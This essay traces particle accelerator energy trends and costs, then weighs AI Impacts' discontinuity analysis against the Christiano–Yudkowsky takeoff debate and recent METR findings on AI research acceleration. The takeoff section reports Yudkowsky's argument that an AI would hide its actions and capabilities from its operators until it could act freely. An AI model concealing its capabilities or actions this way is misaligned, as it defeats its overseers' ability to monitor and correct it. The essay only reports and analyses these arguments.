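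The slowdown of the 1990s therefore depended heavily on one political decision, but that decision had an economic cause, which Panofsky had identified ten years earlier. Supporters of a 20 TeV ring in the desert were then estimating $750 million, or about $40 per MeV of beam energy. Experience at Fermilab suggested something closer to $500 per MeV, and he doubted that physicists could afford a great leap in energy at that price. By 1993 the estimate for the SSC, with its two 20 TeV beams, had reached $11.8 billion, or $590 per MeV. That was roughly $400 in 1983 dollars, so the unit cost had fallen far less than supporters had hoped.

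The SSC would not have kept energy on the trend for long either. By 2026 the seven-year line from the Tevatron reaches a collision energy of 1,100 TeV, more than 27 times the SSC's. By Shiltsev's formula, the accelerator components alone for such a machine would cost $66 billion, and a ring probably could not reach that energy at any price.

### Magnets, radiation and power

The LHC's ring is 4.3 times as long as the Tevatron's, and its magnets are a little less than twice as strong. Together these account for the whole eightfold rise in design energy, and most of the gain came from the longer tunnel. On the seven-year line, collision energy doubles about every four years, but magnet builders needed more than twenty years to double the field.

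Radiation sets a harder limit. In magnets of a given strength, the energy a proton loses per turn grows as the cube of its energy, so a 50 TeV proton would lose about 360 times as much per turn as a 7 TeV proton in the LHC. According to Shiltsev, the resulting heat is a serious problem for superconducting magnets, whose cold parts can absorb only about a watt per metre. He later concluded in *Considerations on Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) that nobody will build a circular proton collider beyond 100 TeV.

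Electron rings reached this problem much sooner. At 105 GeV per beam, LEP radiated 22 MW into its walls, or about 800 watts per metre. Palmer and Gallardo calculated that an electron ring for 500 GeV collisions would need a circumference of 170 kilometres. Shiltsev found that electron collider energies fell after the early 1990s, as physicists built "particle factories" that make known particles in huge numbers for precise study. One such factory in Japan collides beams of about 4 and 7 GeV, for a collision energy about a twentieth of LEP's. Shiltsev attributes the change to what physicists wanted to measure. That is a fair reading, but they had little alternative because a larger electron ring would have cost so much.

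Linear colliders avoid the radiation that particles emit when their paths are bent, but each bunch of particles gets only one chance to collide, so the machines need a lot of power. Panofsky expected the beam power needed for new discoveries to rise as the square of the energy, and suggested that even a single world laboratory could draw at most a gigawatt.

Tigner was right that none of these limits stopped the machines of the 1990s. He placed the limit from electrical power at hundreds of TeV per proton and called such limits "relatively soft and far away". But a collider on the seven-year line from the Tevatron would have passed Shiltsev's 100 TeV in 2011 and reached 200 TeV per beam around 2020. Cost explains why growth slowed when it did, but even with unlimited money, continuing the trend would have required a new type of accelerator by about now.

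### The LHC upgrade and the Future Circular Collider

On 29 June 2026 CERN switched off the LHC for an upgrade that will raise its luminosity but not its energy. Engineers will replace 1.2 kilometres of the ring. The upgraded machine, the HiLumi LHC, should start in 2030 with up to ten times the luminosity of the original design. By Palmer and Gallardo's rule of thumb, that increase is worth about as much to physicists as doubling the energy, but it will not appear on a Livingston plot because the plot tracks only energy.

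CERN's preferred next project would not set an energy record either. According to CERN (2026), the CERN Council, which represents the member states, updated its strategy on 22 May and chose the electron–positron version of the Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee). The 90.7-kilometre ring would collide electrons and positrons at 88 to 365 GeV, mainly to study the Higgs boson, discovered at the LHC in 2012. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives an expected yield of 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years. The FCC-ee's top energy would be less than twice LEP's, and the LHC's constituent energy, about 2.3 TeV, is already about six times that of the FCC-ee.

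A later proton collider in the same tunnel, the FCC-hh, would set a new energy record. CERN's project page, *Future Circular Collider*, describes it only as a possibility, with collision energies up to 100 TeV. A profile of the same title on the recruitment site Gradcracker puts its start in the 2070s.

| Machine | Particles | Collision energy | Planned start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
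| HiLumi LHC | protons | 14 TeV | 2030 | upgrade under way |
| FCC-ee | electrons and positrons | 0.088 to 0.365 TeV | mid to late 2040s | decision due by 2028 |
| FCC-hh | protons | up to 100 TeV | 2070s | possible later stage |

If the FCC-hh reached 100 TeV in 2070, equivalent energy would have risen 54-fold since 2022, or tenfold every 28 years. That is even slower than the growth since the Tevatron.

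Money remains the main obstacle. CERN estimates that the electron machine would cost 15 billion Swiss francs, about a third of it for the tunnel. Private donors have pledged 860 million euros, roughly 5% of the total. *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (Physics Today, 2026) reports Karl Jakobs, who led the strategy process, as saying that CERN would have to find several billion francs beyond its own budget while many member states are spending more on defence. *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, 2026) reported in October that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has expressed doubts about whether the project is affordable. If the money falls short, the second choice is a reduced version with two collision points instead of four and no top-quark programme, which would save only about 15%.

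China has a design for a similar electron–positron ring but left it out of its financial plan for 2026 to 2030. The project's leader, Yifang Wang, told Physics Today that Chinese physicists would seek government support to join the FCC, and would propose their own machine again if CERN had not approved the FCC by 2029.

### Plasma acceleration and muon colliders

Plasma acceleration is one of two proposals that could lead to a new accelerator type. A laser pulse or a bunch of particles drives a wave through ionised gas, and the wave's electric field pushes other particles forward. A single stage can provide 10 to 50 GeV per metre, according to Shiltsev, compared with about 0.02 GeV per metre at Stanford's linear collider, the only one ever built. But a high-energy collider would need many stages in a row, and in the designs he reviewed in 2017 the average fell to about 2 GeV per metre. The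 plasma also scatters the beam, which lowers the luminosity, and very little of the electricity ends up in the particles. He expected the method to need several decades of research before it could be used in a successor to the LHC.

Muon colliders would use rings and magnets much like today's. A muon is a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier, so it loses over a billion times less energy to radiation on the same path. But at rest it decays in about two millionths of a second, though it lasts longer at high speed. Physicists would have to produce muons, gather them into a narrow beam and accelerate them before too many decayed. In 2001 Tigner noted that no method then in use for narrowing a beam, called cooling, was fast enough.

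Muon colliders are attractive because of their lower estimated cost. Shiltsev estimated about $13 billion for a 6 TeV muon collider and $23.5 billion for a 3 TeV electron–positron linear collider, though he warned that the muon machine still needed substantial research to show that it could work. The full energy of a muon collision can be used, as with electrons, so 6 TeV is more than twice the LHC's constituent energy, even though the muon collider would be below the LHC on a chart of total collision energy.

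## What did AI Impacts find, and what does it imply about sudden progress in AI?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to learn whether AI is likely to advance that way. Particle accelerators were one of its cases, and it found no large jump in their energy. The finding is sound, but it is weak evidence about AI, partly because accelerator energy grew so fast that even a 27-fold increase counted as a small jump.

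### The accelerator case study

For AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019), main author Rick Korzekwa read the years and energies of the machines off a Livingston chart in Georg Hoffstaetter's lecture slides for a Cornell accelerator course. The chart showed equivalent energy, so Korzekwa converted each point into three other measures: particle energy, collision energy, and the Lorentz factor (a particle's total energy divided by its rest energy). He treated each measure as a single exponential trend and found no discontinuity, or sudden advance, worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in any of them.

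At a given energy, lighter particles have higher Lorentz factors. An electron in LEP, at 105 GeV, had a Lorentz factor of about 205,000, while a proton in the LHC, at 6.8 TeV, has a factor of about 7,200. Different machines therefore hold the record on different measures. This makes the agreement between the measures more informative, although all three come from the same chart.

Korzekwa reported only this absence of jumps and did not claim that progress stays smooth when one technology replaces another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the whole investigation, describes accelerators as having "progressed fairly smoothly" but leaves open how often a new kind of technology causes a jump. For accelerators, the inference that new technology keeps growth going comes from writers such as Ekers. AI Impacts' own data include changes of technology that did cause jumps,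 such as the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. For each new record, the researchers divide the gain by the average rate of progress up to the previous record, which gives the number of years the gain would have taken at that rate. They then subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose a quantity grew by two units a year until it reached 600, and five years later an invention took it to 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

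AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it represents more than a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke from a well-established trend.

On Livingston's line, where energy rises tenfold every six years, the calculation becomes

discontinuity = 6 × log₁₀(new record / old record) − years between them

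A ten-year discontinuity therefore needs a machine 10^(10/6), or about 46, times above the trend.

The ISR, the first proton collider, is a good candidate for a sudden jump because colliding two beams was a large change of method. The previous record was 76 GeV, set in 1967 by a fixed-target machine at Serpukhov. The ISR opened in 1971 and produced collisions of up to 62 GeV, equivalent to a beam of about 2,050 GeV hitting a fixed target, or 27 times Serpukhov's energy. That is 8.6 years of progress in four years, so the ISR was only 4.6 years ahead of the trend.

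The table applies the same formula to later machines, including the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider.

| New machine | Previous record | Gain in equivalent energy | Years of progress | Years taken | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, 1971 | Serpukhov, 1967 | 27 times | 8.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| CERN proton–antiproton collider, 1981 | ISR, 1971 | 76 times | 11.3 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Tevatron, 1987 | CERN collider, 1981 | 11 times | 6.3 | 6 | 0.3 |
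| SSC, if it had opened in 1999 | Tevatron, 1987 | 490 times | 16.2 | 12 | 4.2 |
| LHC at 7 TeV, 2010 | Tevatron, 1987 | 15 times | 7.1 | 23 | −16 |

AI Impacts recalculates the past rate as new records arrive, whereas the table uses Livingston's rate throughout. The rate makes little difference here. With Panofsky's slower rate of tenfold every seven years, the ISR's lead grows to six years, well short of ten. Misreading a machine's energy on the chart by a factor of two shifts its result by less than two years, so such errors matter little too.

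The result is also the same in collision energy, which halves both the gain and the past rate on a logarithmic scale. In beam energy, however, the ISR set no record, because each of its beams had less than half the energy of Serpukhov's.

### What the test can miss

A jump measured in years of progress looks smaller when the trend is steeper. Grace's list of large discontinuities includes the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Ships had been growing so slowly that this represented around 400 years of progress, whereas a fivefold jump in the equivalent energy of particle accelerators would represent about four years.

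Accelerator energy was almost certain not to show a jump equal to a hundred years of progress. At Livingston's rate, a hundred years of progress would multiply energy by about 5 × 10¹⁶, but the total increase from the machines of 1930 to the LHC was a factor of about 10¹². Only the ten-year threshold was therefore a real test for discontinuities.

Measuring a jump by how many years ahead of the trend it came is still reasonable for some purposes. The ISR came less than five years earlier than a laboratory director in 1967 would have expected if the trend continued. But it gave physicists 27 times the equivalent energy available before, and for someone worried about the effects of a new technology, the size of the jump may matter more than how early it came.

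Only five machines set records for equivalent energy between 1967 and 2010. Across all its cases, AI Impacts found that about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. At that rate, a trend with twenty records would have about a 75% chance of containing none, so one smooth trend is not very surprising.

The method also ignores slowdowns by design. Because it subtracts the years that passed, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden return to trend does not count as a discontinuity. The LHC's result of −16 years means only that there was no discontinuity. Korzekwa's conclusion does not mention that growth slowed sharply after about 1990.

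### Accelerators among the other cases

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. (Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in others.) Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Grace's well-known figure of ten is the number of events that caused these jumps. One event can cause jumps in several trends, as the 1919 transatlantic flight did for passenger travel and military delivery.

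Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic faster, and Grace's explanation of the aeroplane case helps show why accelerators were different. Early planes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to compete. Their speed kept improving while their range grew. By the time they could cross the ocean, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gradual progress appeared in the record as a single jump.

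Most accelerator types faced no such barrier. Even the first small cyclotron was a working accelerator that physicists could keep improving. Proton colliders are a partial exception, because they had to wait for denser beams. That may be why the ISR had the largest lead in the table.

Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace notes that they used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass to work, and came from a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Accelerator builders, by contrast, used the same electric and magnetic forces throughout, and their budgets grew over decades.

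AI Impacts deliberately looked for cases that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats the 32% figure as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general.

Nuño Sempere, who had separately investigated some of the same trends, tried to correct for this selection. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with discontinuities in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of them big, and guessed that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust. That gives four out of 50, or roughly 10%.

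Sempere's sample is better for estimating a base rate, but his measurements are much rougher. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and the step from twelve to four is a guess. For AI he raised the estimate to about 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 had impressed him, and he said he had not done this in a principled way. Accelerators are consistent with either figure, since under both most technologies never have a large, robust discontinuity.

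### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

AI Impacts did this work partly because researchers disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability or impact. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects takeoff to be continuous but still very fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he predicts that it will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

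Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the world. The usual objection is that human ancestors became far more capable than chimpanzees after fairly small changes to the brain. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so large improvements in those abilities were still available. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to find such improvements early.

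Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that AI could become superintelligent very suddenly. He accepts that precursors will exist, but denies that their effects must be in proportion to their technology. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them could act. World output might stay on trend until then, in his view, because regulators delay useful products and a deceptive AI would conceal what it could do. He wrote that some step in the process will always look continuous, but that the real world can still change discontinuously.

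Astral Codex Ten lists Christiano's main examples as world output, chess engines, computers and ships, and Yudkowsky's as nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and human evolution. Accelerators enter the dispute only indirectly, through Grace's collection of historical trends.

The accelerator record gives Christiano some support. Physicists worked directly on raising energy for decades, and the record energy rose without a ten-year jump even as the machines changed completely. He would predict this for a quantity that people are trying hard to improve. Grace lists it as an open question whether such trends jump less often than others.

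But accelerators also illustrate Yudkowsky's point. To make an antiproton, a proton striking another at rest must create a new proton as well, so the collision needs the rest energy of four protons. With m as the proton's rest energy, the collision formula gives

(4m)² = 2mE + 2m², so E = 7m ≈ 6.6 GeV

Below that energy, the collision cannot produce antiprotons. Berkeley's Bevatron crossed the threshold, and physicists there discovered the antiproton in 1955. On a Livingston plot, the Bevatron still falls near the trend line. Its builders could calculate the threshold in advance, but nobody has a comparable formula for the point at which an AI could reliably deceive its operators.

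### Feedback and funding

The pace of progress in accelerators depended on human engineers, since accelerators do not design their successors, and on years of public funding for each machine. Physicists learned about particles from the Tevatron's collisions, but this did not make them any faster at designing magnets.

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI will differ here. He says the steady improvement of computer chips reflects how fast human engineers work, so there is no reason to expect the same pace once much faster minds design the chips. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually.

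Some of that acceleration may already be happening. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

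A doubling does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to bring about the next. He became moderately more confident that it would, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

### How AI trends have steepened

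Two other METR reports from November 2026 show that progress can speed up a great deal without any single large jump. One of them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates how fast models' time horizons are growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The report estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate was every seven months, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*. Growth has therefore gone from roughly threefold to tenfold a year, whereas accelerator energy took six years to rise tenfold.

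The best time horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. At the old rate, that growth would have taken 33 months, but it took 20, so AI was about a year ahead of its earlier trend. The comparison is approximate because METR had moved to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

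AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is almost useless on a trend this steep. Even at the old rate, ten years of progress multiplies task length by about 145,000. To count as a discontinuity in March 2025, a new model would have had to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work.

The other METR report concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

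Nine months at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one, which puts OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. The ISR had the same lead, but OpenAI's is spread over several models. If the new rate continued for 20 months in total, the lead would reach ten years. AI Impacts' method might still never record a discontinuity, because each model would add only a small part of the gain, and the faster trend becomes the baseline once a few points support it.

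METR fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, so its analysis could not have shown a jump at that point. In Grace's data, 15 of the 38 trends had bends, or sharp changes in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one bend coincided with a jump, or discontinuity. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

The bend may also exaggerate how much underlying progress sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, part of the fast period was catching up after a slow one, much as the Tevatron's early lead makes the later slowdown in accelerators look worse.

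Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Other measures do show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.
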